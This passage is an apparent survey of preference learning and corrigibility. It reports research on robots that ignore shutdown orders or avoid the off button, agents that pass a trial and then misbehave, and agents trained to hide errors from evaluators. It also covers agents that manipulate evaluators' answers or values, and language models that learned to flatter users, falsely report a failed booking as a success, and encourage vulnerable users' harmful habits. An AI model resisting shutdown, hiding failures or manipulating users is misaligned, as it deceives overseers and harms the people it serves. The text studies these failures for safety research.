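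The disaster happens in the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, and it lowers the average value by 2.5. The average would be negative even if the robot earned the maximum of 2 in all other cases. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the robot ignores an order to shut down. It treats the order as evidence about θ, but no value of θ would make shutting down the better choice.

The earlier theorems don't apply here because they assume that the robot draws correct conclusions about θ. The robot would have obeyed if it had suspected the error. For example, if it had put a 10% chance on the sign being wrong and believed that the human gave mistaken orders at most 1% of the time, an order to shut down would have raised the probability of the disastrous case from 5% to at least 84%, and the robot would have stopped. Carey replies that, to be safe in general, a robot would have to be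 uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all those possibilities is intractable.

Testing the robot's model catches only some errors. One proposal is to make the robot follow orders for a trial period and defer permanently if its model fails to predict them. Carey imagines a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one. If the human repeatedly orders the good action, the robot thinks it has predicted her perfectly, so it passes the test and carries out the bad action once the trial ends.

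Programming the robot to obey shutdown orders restores a positive average value of 0.9, unless the robot can avoid the button. A standard remedy is to give the robot, when it shuts down, the reward it expected from continuing. In a simple version, the robot allows shutdown if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the button if doing so would slightly increase it, for instance because it can use the button's parts for something else. Carey favours a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can verify and that the robot has no incentive to remove, even if much of its other code is wrong. He considers such a system feasible but does not specify its design.

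### When the agent has nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to relying on uncertainty applies even without a programming error. If an agent defers only because it can learn from being corrected, it will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. In the off-switch example, it stops when its confidence exceeds the human's reliability. It may stop sooner if it expects to learn her values anyway by watching her, because it then has a reason to stay switched on now and act on what it learns later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. Their robot can learn only from the human's decision at the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

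Uncertainty that no evidence could resolve doesn't help either, because the agent will act on the average of the remaining candidate value functions. The agent may also be uncertain about the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that is certain it should fill the universe with paperclips and unsure only which colour humanity likes best.

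Defenders reply that the problem lies in the agent's assumptions. If its candidates include the true target and its answer model is right, evidence will tend to make it confident in that target. If it then resists being switched off, that is because the principal is making a mistake by her own standards. This is correct, but the off switch is there in case the designers made an error they don't know about. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests that such errors could easily go unnoticed, since a wrong assumption about the planner can fit all of a person's behaviour.

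Another reply is that uncertainty could be a useful temporary protection, because new situations will keep real agents uncertain about what people want for a long time. But this protection depends on how confident the agent is about the action it is considering, and three misleading answers can be enough to make it too confident.

An agent could also learn that its principal wants to stay in control of it, one of Christiano's examples of a narrow goal with broad effects. If making the decision herself were worth 1 point to her, even the 99.9% confident robot should defer, since deferring would be worth 10.49 points and acting at once 9.98. This reason to defer remains as the robot becomes more certain, but the robot has to learn how much control matters to her, and it could get that wrong too.

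*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent that maximises a single sum of rewards can meet all of five standard conditions for accepting correction across a broad class of environments. Instead of relying on uncertainty, it gives the agent separate safety objectives that always take priority over its task. The agent considers the task reward only when choosing among actions that the safety objectives permit, so becoming more confident about the task doesn't give it a reason to disable its off switch. Designers have to specify the safety objectives explicitly, and an error in them could still make the agent unsafe.

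## Principals who see only part of the facts or are still learning what they want

A principal who has no systematic bias and answers every question sincerely and carefully can still mislead an agent. She can judge only the part of its work she sees, and she may not yet know what she likes.

### Judging an agent by its log

Most theories of learning from comparisons assume that the person sees everything the agent did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop this assumption. In their model, the principal acts as an evaluator who sees an observation o, such as a log file, and has to guess the full history h behind it. Her belief B(h | o) is the probability she gives to each history that could have produced o. She values the observation at the average return of those histories, where the return G(h) is the total reward of a history by her true values:

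V(o) = sum over histories h of B(h | o) × G(h)

When the principal compares two observations, she makes the usual Boltzmann errors, but her choices depend on V, how good each history looks to her, instead of on its true value G. A standard learner assumes that she saw everything, so it treats V as G. If each history always produces the same observation, the learner can learn V for every history from unlimited comparisons, and it then trains the agent to maximise V.

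In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver on a user's computer and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1 and a working copy of CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5, plus 1 more if the agent used an option that suppresses error messages, because the user dislikes hidden failures. The evaluator sees only the log. If the log shows only the driver installation, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error.

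Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time, and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a short log hides a failure. The evaluator then values a short log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. An openly logged failure is worth −4 and a hidden one −5, so hiding a failure lowers the true value from −4 to −5 but raises the evaluator's estimate from −4 to −2. The table compares this case with a harder installation, which succeeds 10% of the time, and a more suspicious evaluator, who is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure.

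| Plan | True value, easy installation | Apparent value, easy installation | True value, hard installation | Apparent value, hard installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation is easy, the agent should log its errors, but the learner trains it to hide them. When the installation is hard, the agent should stop after installing the driver, but a suspicious evaluator would take stopping as a sign of a hidden failure. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, so that the evaluator can see from the log that it hid nothing.

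Making the evaluator more suspicious solves only the first problem. With these numbers, hiding errors looks better than logging them until her suspicion reaches 5/6. But if an attempt succeeds less than a third of the time, the best plan is to stop, and no level of suspicion leads this learner to choose that plan.

Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. They prove that a standard learner that ends up with the wrong policy always shows at least one of them. The reason is simple arithmetic. For any policy,

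apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If the learned policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, the evaluator either overestimates it more than she does the best policy or underestimates it less. In the first case the agent has gained by misleading her, and in the second it has accepted a worse result to correct her underestimate. The agent need not intend to deceive her, since training rewards whatever looks good.

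The evaluator could avoid the mistake if she knew how the agent behaved. Once the agent always tries CUDA and hides its errors, every short log is the result of a hidden failure, and she would value the log at −5 if she knew this. Lang and colleagues show that apparent value equals true value for an evaluator who knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly, but they consider such an evaluator unrealistic.

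Similar failures have occurred in practice. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People who watched it on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. They also cite a 2024 study in which language models misled people who lacked the time or skill to check the models' answers and programs.

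### Working backwards from the evaluator's beliefs

If the learner knows what the evaluator believes, it can sometimes work out the true return from her answers. In another example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs Python and can then add the NumPy library. A successful NumPy installation does not appear in the log unless the agent asks for detailed output, which the user dislikes. Python alone is worth 1, Python with NumPy is worth 6, and Python with NumPy and a detailed log is worth 5.

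Suppose the evaluator thinks there is only a 10% chance that a short log means NumPy is installed. The log looks worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, so a standard learner trains the agent to produce detailed logs. A learner that knows about the 10% can do better:

1. Three other histories each leave a distinctive log, so the evaluator's answers reveal how they compare. Doing nothing is worth 0, installing Python and then failing at NumPy is worth 0, and failing at NumPy without Python is worth −1.
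2. Returns are sums of rewards for single steps, so a failure at NumPy costs the same with or without Python. Python alone must therefore be worth 0 + 1 = 1.
3. The short log looks worth 1.5, so 1.5 = 0.1 × (value of Python with NumPy) + 0.9 × 1, which gives 6.

The agent then installs NumPy quietly, as it should.

Lang and colleagues also prove exactly when this kind of reconstruction works. Let D be the difference between a rival return function and the true one. Apart from a constant, which never matters, the rival fits all the evaluator's answers if and only if D is itself a sum of step rewards and averages to zero under her beliefs:

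sum over histories h of B(h | o) × D(h) = 0, for every observation o

If D = 0 is the only solution, her answers identify the return. Otherwise, no number of comparisons will settle the matter.

Ambiguity remains in the CUDA example. A successful installation is worth 11 and produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the learner can infer from her answers only that their values average 11. A value function that assigns 1 to success with messages left visible and 21 to success with messages suppressed fits her answers equally well, and it could lead the agent to hide errors even though the learner has a perfect model of her beliefs.

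In simulations of four cases, two from each example, the standard learner never found the best policy. The learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth it still hid errors, and Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because ambiguity remained in that case too. Showing the evaluator the full list of commands for a few installations would remove the ambiguity about suppressed messages. Lang and colleagues mention that complete observations, which are harder to provide, could be mixed with easier partial ones.

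The learner also needs an accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs, which vary from person to person. Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, a sufficiently small error in this model causes only a small error in the inferred return. Larger errors can change the agent's decision. If the learner in the NumPy example assumed 20% instead of 10%, it would infer that a quiet success was worth 3.5 instead of 6, and the agent would go back to detailed logs.

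### Beliefs about features instead of whole histories

Nobody who reads a log assigns a probability to every possible history. Lang and Forré therefore model something simpler, which is how strongly the evaluator believes each of several features to be present. Her values give every feature a weight, and the same weights apply to what is there and to what she thinks is there:

true value = sum over features of (actual strength × weight)

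reported value = sum over features of (believed strength × weight)

In one example, the agent writes code, and the features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator rates four pieces of code. One contains a vulnerability that she misses, so she rates it as ordinary valid code. None of her ratings depends on how she feels about vulnerabilities, so a value function that rewards vulnerabilities fits her feedback perfectly.

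A fifth piece of code solves the problem if it is valid but has a vulnerability that she notices. Suppose she rates it −9 and gives a rating of 1 to the code whose vulnerability she missed. The two pieces have the same features, but she believes that only one of them has a flaw. The weight of a vulnerability must therefore be −9 − 1 = −10, and the learner can correct her rating of the other piece from 1 to −9. A learner that assumed she had noticed both flaws would have two contradictory ratings of the same features.

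The evaluator doesn't have to understand everything she rates, as long as the features of each possible history are a weighted combination of the features she believed she saw in the cases she rated. This condition suggests asking about cases where she can recognise a feature that she misses elsewhere.

The same method could help Henrik's shopping agent with the grapefruit juice. If he refuses another food because its label warns that it interferes with his medicine, the agent can estimate how much he minds such interactions. It can then use that weight to estimate, before telling him about the juice, how much he would want it if he knew it interfered too. This only works if the agent knows about the juice's interaction, and if Henrik's dislike of interactions adds to his other reasons in the same way for both products.

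A learner rarely knows which features a person uses. Lang and Forré show that it can instead use a model that *covers* the true one, meaning one that can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can. If the covering model also leaves no ambiguity, any values the learner finds that fit the feedback give the correct return.

They illustrate this with a robot hand that should press a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator sees the grid from below, so she can't tell the upper row from the lower one, but she doesn't care whether the scene is rotated or mirrored. She thinks in terms of only three arrangements of hand and button, while the learner can track all sixteen. Her feedback still identifies the return if the learner assumes that rotated and mirror-image arrangements have equal value. Without that assumption it doesn't, because the learner can't rule out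 a function that rewards pressing in one arrangement and penalises it equally in the mirror image.

A covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so a learner that allows for more features generally needs feedback on more varied cases. Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internal representations of large AI models, which may contain the concepts people use. They present this as a preliminary proposal and don't test it.

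### When the learner misjudges the situation

The agent may also see only part of the facts. When Henrik prefers salty snacks to soup, he may be shopping for a party, and an agent that thinks he is shopping for himself will misread his answer. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses this kind of error. Its learner estimates a hidden state, which might include the user's goals, from what it observes and an imperfect model of how that state changes. It then uses those estimates to learn a reward function from comparisons.

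They prove an upper limit on the error in the learned reward function, with three parts:

- A statistical part, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of comparisons N grows.
- A part that comes from the learner's mistaken beliefs about the hidden state.
- A part that comes from a correction that keeps the calculation stable.

More comparisons reduce only the statistical part. The other two parts together are roughly proportional to the square root of the average belief error, so halving them requires cutting that error to a quarter. Once the number of comparisons, N, reaches roughly a problem-dependent factor divided by the belief error, the learner gains more from understanding the situation better than from asking for more comparisons.

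This is an upper limit, so the error in any given case may be lower. The proof also requires either that the hidden state depends less and less on its distant past or that observations are similar enough across states, so that mistakes in the learner's estimates don't build up. It assumes that the person's answers follow from correct beliefs, so it doesn't cover an evaluator misled by a short log. That evaluator's mistaken beliefs would have to be modelled separately.

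### Watching someone who is still learning

Someone who has just started watching films may try several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best. An observer who assumes that she already knows her preferences will misinterpret her early choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how well an observer can infer the preferences of someone who is still learning them. In each round, the person takes an action and finds out how rewarding it was. The observer sees only her actions and estimates her reward function after each one.

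Any guarantee requires an assumption about how the principal learns, and researchers have considered two. A *no-regret learner* may choose in any way, as long as her average loss per round, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. A *Boltzmann learner* chooses with Boltzmann errors based on her current estimate of each action's reward, and her estimates converge to the truth.

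They also measure the observer's error in three ways:

- *Best-response distance* is the reward lost by taking the action that the observer's estimate ranks highest.
- *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, compares the Boltzmann choices that the estimate predicts with those that the true rewards would produce.
- The *maximum norm* is the largest error in the estimated reward of any action.

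Each measure is a total over all rounds, and the observer succeeds if the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average error goes to zero. The results are the same for one repeated choice and for tasks with many states:

| Learner | Best action | Choice probabilities | Size of every reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Boltzmann | Open | Open | Possible |

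The proof that an observer can find the best action of a no-regret learner takes only a few lines. The observer simply guesses that whatever she did last is best. Its loss on each round is then equal to her loss on the round before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first guess, which is arbitrary, loses at most 1, so

observer's total loss ≤ 1 + learner's total loss

Suppose thrillers are worth 1 to the viewer, comedies 0.6 and westerns 0. She watches a western, a comedy, a thriller, another comedy and then only thrillers. She loses 1 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.8, so the observer loses at most 1.8 + 1 = 2.8, or 0.0028 per evening over 1,000 evenings. In a task with many states, the observer repeats her last action in each state, and the added 1 becomes the number of states.

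This strategy reveals nothing about her other preferences. A viewer who watches only thrillers from the first evening has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and the other two genres 0, or if all three are worth 1/3. The two reward functions differ by 2/3 in the value of a thriller, so any estimate of that value is wrong by at least 1/3 under one of them. Over 1,000 evenings, the observer's total error is at least 333 under one of the two, whatever method it uses.

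Knowing only the best action helps little once circumstances change. If the thrillers disappear from the service, the observer cannot tell whether to recommend a comedy or a western. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this and say we would want a reward function that still leads to good behaviour in a different environment.

A Boltzmann learner reveals more because she never stops choosing inferior options, and she chooses the worst ones least often. The observer counts her choices and uses the formula to convert their frequencies into differences in value. With β = 1, a viewer who has settled into watching 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% westerns values a thriller ln(60/30) = 0.69 more than a comedy. Her early choices distort the count, but their influence fades. If she picked at random for the first 30 evenings, the estimate would be about 0.64 after 300 evenings and 0.69 after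 3,000.

The observer has to know β, and the guarantee applies only after the principal has tried every action. The guarantee is also weak when she chooses some actions very rarely. In tasks with many states, errors count for less in states she seldom visits.

The entries marked "open" are partly understood, at least for one repeated choice. Small errors in the estimated rewards cause only small losses, so an observer that learns the size of every reward also learns the best action, and similar reasoning applies to choice probabilities. For one repeated choice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture a stronger bound, proportional to β√(number of actions × number of rounds), that doesn't get worse when some actions are rare. With many states, their conjectured bound also depends on the number of states.

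The two kinds of learner behave differently in the long run. The viewer who has settled at 60%, 30% and 10% still loses about 0.39 per evening on average, so she never becomes a no-regret learner. If people make fewer mistakes as they gain experience, they gradually stop providing the information the Boltzmann result relies on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that their Boltzmann learner must eventually estimate every reward perfectly, which real people don't do.

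The observer can't check the no-regret assumption either, because it never sees the rewards. Someone who found her favourite genre on the first evening behaves exactly like someone stuck in a habit. Treating her repeated choice as her favourite is therefore a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

### What questions could add, and when to ask them

The observer in these results only watches. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) lets the learner influence a person's behavior while inferring her reward function, as when a car meets a pedestrian. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer could gain by acting through the person it watches, but they don't consider an observer that asks questions.

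Asking questions would avoid the impossibility result in the three-genre example. Asking "Would you mind watching a comedy instead?" distinguishes a viewer who values only thrillers from one who likes all genres equally, even if she would never have chosen a comedy. A standard gamble could then measure the size of the difference.

This assumes that she knows the answer. While she is still learning, her answers reflect her current estimates, and someone who has never seen a western can only guess. The agent's answer model should therefore depend on her experience. Suppose she has a 60% chance of naming whichever of two genres she would prefer before she has tried either, and a 90% chance afterwards. An early answer multiplies the odds that she prefers the genre she names by 1.5, and a later one multiplies them by 9, so one later answer is stronger evidence than five early ones, even if those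 five were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because they would all rest on the same guess. The agent should first ask which genres she has seen.

It may also be better to wait before asking. In the three-plan example, asking "A or B?" was worth nothing when the answer was 55% reliable and 3 when it was 90% reliable. If a small trial of both plans would raise the principal's reliability from 55% to 90%, the agent should arrange it whenever the combined burden of the trial and the question is less than 3. What she tries may also change what she likes, which is a different problem from finding out what she already likes.

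Experience helps only if the person can observe the results. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the person learns the true reward of each action after taking it, but Henrik may never connect the juice with his blood pressure. Asking him later would not help, because he would be just as mistaken and more confident. The agent would have to tell him about his medicine or ask about a product whose risk he already understands.

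## Questions that influence the answer

If the agent tells Henrik that grapefruit juice interferes with his medicine, he will answer its next question about juice differently, which is the purpose of telling him. But an agent can also change answers in less welcome ways. The wording of a question can shift what a person says without changing her values, and questions and suggestions can also change the values themselves. An agent may also start to pursue the answer for its own sake, instead of using it as evidence of what she values.

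### The same choice in different words

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 Americans and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people (72%) chose the certain programme.

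Tversky and Kahneman gave a second group of 155 people the same problem, but described the programmes by how many people would die. Under one programme, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain programme, although the outcomes were the same as those described to the first group.

No value function over outcomes can explain a shift of 50 percentage points between identical outcomes. An agent that applies the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 would infer from answers to the "saved" wording that the certain programme is worth 0.94 more than the gamble, and from answers to the "die" wording that it is worth 1.27 less. If the two wordings bias the answers equally in opposite directions, the true difference is −0.16 and each wording shifts the agent's estimate by 1.1. But as with the bets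 and their prices, the agent can't tell from the answers alone which version distorts what people value.

An agent can discover this effect only if it varies the wording of its questions. It can then put more trust in a preference that stays the same across wordings. If the answers differ, it can show the person both versions and let her reconsider, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did with their gamblers.

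### Pointing at a strawberry

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes an AI whose task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. During training, one person puts objects on the pedestal and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. Later the AI supplies the objects itself. It could get her to press the button by putting a realistic plastic strawberry on the pedestal, or it could build a small robot to press the button.

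More training data may not prevent this. A chain of causes leads from the strawberry to the woman's perception of it, then to her judgement and finally to her finger pressing the button. The designers want the AI to learn about the strawberry, but the labels come from the finger. Suppose she slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. Her slip explains that label better than any fact about strawberries, so an AI clever enough to understand the whole chain will predict the labels better with "whatever gets the button pressed" than with "strawberry".

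Experiments can make the problem worse. If the AI presses the button while the pedestal is empty, the result supports the theory that only the button matters. Giving a third person an override button would give the AI one more person to manipulate. Arbital suggests that the AI could describe the competing interpretations in words and ask its users which one they meant. The AI could also stay close to the training examples by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. Designers might try to stop the AI from using a model of the woman's psychology, but such a model could reappear in a very complicated definition of a strawberry. Arbital still says machine learning might be able to solve the problem.

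A similar chain leads from a principal's values, through her judgement, to her answer. Yudkowsky points out in *User manipulation* that an agent built to follow instructions will, by default, expect to do better if its users give it easier ones, so it has a reason to influence what they ask for.

### A loaded question about three plans

A small change to the three-plan example shows how this affects an agent's choice of question. Plan B is now worth 7 under u2 instead of 10:

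| Plan | Value if u1 is the target | Value if u2 is the target | Expected value before asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The agent can ask a neutral question, "A or B?", which the principal answers correctly. It can also ask a leading question, "You'd prefer A, wouldn't you?", and she will say yes whatever her values are.

| Question | What the agent expects | True expected value |
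|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Loaded, and the agent takes the answer at face value | 10 | 5 |
| Loaded, and the agent allows for the wording | 6 | 6 |

The neutral question leads to plan A half the time and plan B half the time, for an average of 8.5. An agent that takes answers at face value can foresee that the loaded question will produce an A, and that it will then believe in u1 and expect 10 from plan A. It therefore prefers the loaded question. But u2 is the target half the time, so plan A is worth 5 on average, less than the 6 the agent could have had without asking.

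In the original example, B was worth 10 under u2, so the agent would have expected 10 from either question and had no reason to steer the answer. Here it steers the answer because a principal with target u1 is easier to satisfy.

An agent that accounts for the question's wording knows that she would say A under either candidate. By Bayes' rule, her answer would leave the agent's beliefs unchanged, so the agent would carry out plan C for 6. It asks the neutral question instead.

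The misguided agent uses one model to predict the answer and a contradictory one to interpret it. It predicts the answer correctly but interprets it as if the question's wording had no effect. An agent that used the same model for both could not expect to become certain of u1, because its probabilities for u1 after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is, must average to its current probability of 0.5. Training by trial and error can easily produce the contradiction, because it finds the wording that scores highest under a scoring rule that ignores how wording affects the answer.

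The remedy assumes that the agent knows the question is loaded, though in this example it doesn't need to know how loaded. If it believes the wording would lead even a few principals with target u2 to say A, it expects less than 8.5 from the loaded question. But if it thinks the wording has no effect, it sees no difference between the two questions and may ask the loaded one because it is quicker. The remedy also assumes that the principal's values are fixed before the agent speaks, and that the agent judges plans by those values and not by what it will believe afterwards.

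### Learning processes that an agent can steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study this problem in general. They define a learning process as a rule that gives the probability of each reward function after any complete history of actions and observations. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment determines the reward function, or at least its probabilities, and the agent's actions affect only how much it finds out:

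P(R | history) = sum over environments μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

The process is *riggable* if the agent can change the reward function it expects to end up with, on average, by choosing different actions. Otherwise it is unriggable.

The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1.

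| What the child believes | Type of process | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The choice of parent can change the answer, but not in a direction the child can predict |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks a career by picking a parent |

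Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than some other policy by every reward function it might learn. An agent with a riggable process may choose such a policy, at least after a suitable relabelling of the reward functions. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. But asking the father would have been better by either reward function.

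They also trained simulated agents on a small grid, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1 and the mother's answer counted as correct. When the mother was certain to say "banker", an agent with the riggable process still went to ask her before it collected the money. It earned 9.5, while an agent that used her predictable answer without asking earned 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the riggable agent avoided them. Without asking, it gave each career a weight of one half, so it collected the money and counted its reward as 4.9. Its true reward was −0.1, compared with 0.9 for the other agent.

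An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. The agent's goal is for its side to win, but before the toss it can change the goal to making its side lose. The process is unriggable because the chance that the agent will want white to win is one half either way. But the agent changes the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

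The three-plan agent could make a similar mistake. Suppose it can ask a question so confusing that the principal always names the wrong plan. If the agent takes her answer at face value, it still thinks A and B are equally likely and expects 8.5, but it always gets 0. Checking that its beliefs don't shift on average would not reveal the problem.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has the same best behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. But the uninfluenceable process may learn a different set of reward functions. For the child whose parents answer independently, one such process uses 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's reward whenever both parents would say "banker", so it penalises success as a doctor.

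One remedy is to base the target on what would have happened without the agent's interference. If designers tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write one itself. It gains nothing by doing this if they instead tell it to maximise the function that someone *would have* written if the agent had been off.

This protects Henrik from manipulation, but it prevents the agent from helping him reach a better answer. If the agent had been off, he would still have asked for the juice. The designers could instead use what he would say after the agent told him about his medicine and asked a neutral question, but they would have to specify that conversation in advance. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that designers would have to rigorously define even terms like "asking" and "parent". They also say that a process people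 can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### Why separate sources help

An agent's evidence can also be wrong without deliberate steering. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower and receives the highest possible reading. They proved the half-maximal regret bound that Armstrong and Mindermann later borrowed. The bound applies when any pattern of corruption is possible.

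They also show that an agent can fail badly even if it knows that readings may be wrong and treats them only as evidence. Suppose there are ten places with readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the agent knows that at most two are wrong. It settles on the place with a reading of 1. But that place could really be worth 0.1, and the place with a reading of 0.1 could be worth 1. The agent would then lose 0.9 at every step and never find out, because it only gets a reading for a place while it is there.

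The solution is to let the agent learn about a place from somewhere else, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen whether it is good to stand in the shower. Suppose the kitchen and the shower are each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of the rooms gives the agent faulty information. If the agent can learn about each room only from inside it, and it reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, the true values could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1. If it receives reports about both rooms in each room, and both times they give 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower, those must be the true values, because otherwise both rooms would have given it faulty information.

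Everitt and colleagues prove a general version. If at most q places give faulty information, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can observe each one from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q places. In the second case, most of the reports must be correct, so three places are enough if one is faulty. They conclude that agents are likely to be safest when they have several kinds of evidence, such as stories, observed behaviour and careful evaluations by a supervisor. An agent with only one source can limit the damage by choosing at random among several high-scoring options.

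Henrik's agent could compare what he says today with his answers on other days and with what he told his doctor. Like repeating a question, this helps only if the sources don't share a mistake, but Henrik's ignorance about his medicine affects what he says to everyone.

### When the agent changes what the principal values

Suppose the loaded question about plan A persuades the principal, so that her target becomes u1 even if it was u2 before. Her answer is then sincere, and a perfect answer model will confirm it. Plan A is worth 10 by her new values, but only 5 on average by the values she held before the question. By those earlier values, the neutral question would have led to 8.5. The agent can know all these numbers and still not know which question to ask, because the choice depends on which set of values it should use.

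Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this problem with a reward function that depends on the person's state of mind, which the agent can affect. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one +100. After three the total is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of his ratings will convert him. Before converting, Bob would never want to see such material, even as a believer, but afterwards he would always want it. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

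They compare eight ways to choose whose judgement counts:

| Who judges each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at that moment | Rewards the agent for making them easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores everything they objected to earlier |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early values |
| The person as they would have become without the agent | Gives up on helping them improve their values |
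| The person at that moment, if the agent leaves their development unchanged | May leave the agent almost nothing to do |
| The person at that moment, with the agent looking only one step ahead | Still allows some harmful influence |
| One privileged version of the person | Someone has to choose the version |
| Every version, each of which must prefer the result to inaction | Often permits only inaction |

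An agent that judges outcomes by a person's original values may still change those values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. An agent that serves his original values will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he loses 10 points per step by his new values.

Limiting how far ahead the agent plans helps only in some cases. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of cases, an agent that maximizes the sum of a person's momentary satisfaction will change that person's values if it plans far enough ahead and the change raises satisfaction in the long run. A short horizon removes that incentive but creates others. For example, only a system that plans ahead will avoid clickbait, which pleases a user today but makes her trust the system less later.

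The cautious last option in the table allows some influence, such as teaching, if every version of the person would welcome it. But it would not let the system show Bob anything his original self rejects. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. Designers therefore can't tell from the numbers which changes are legitimate, and they need a normative assumption to decide. This is true even if they know every reward function the person could have, which is more than a real agent would know.

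*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes to limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would develop under a baseline policy. This would rule out sudden conversions while still letting values change. But the limit applies equally to good and bad changes, and someone has to choose the baseline. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that values also change across generations and when circumstances shift, so an assistant that keeps serving the preferences it once inferred will become outdated.

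### Language models trained on their users' approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI released the update. Three days later, it began to withdraw it.

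Training on user ratings can teach a model to deceive users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. The users couldn't see what the tool had done and gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

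In another task, the model acted as a therapist. Some simulated users gave good ratings when it encouraged harmful habits such as drug use, and the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their habits, while it treated everyone else properly. As with the loaded question, the model learned how to get approval from each user, and the scoring rule rewarded that approval regardless of how the model obtained it.

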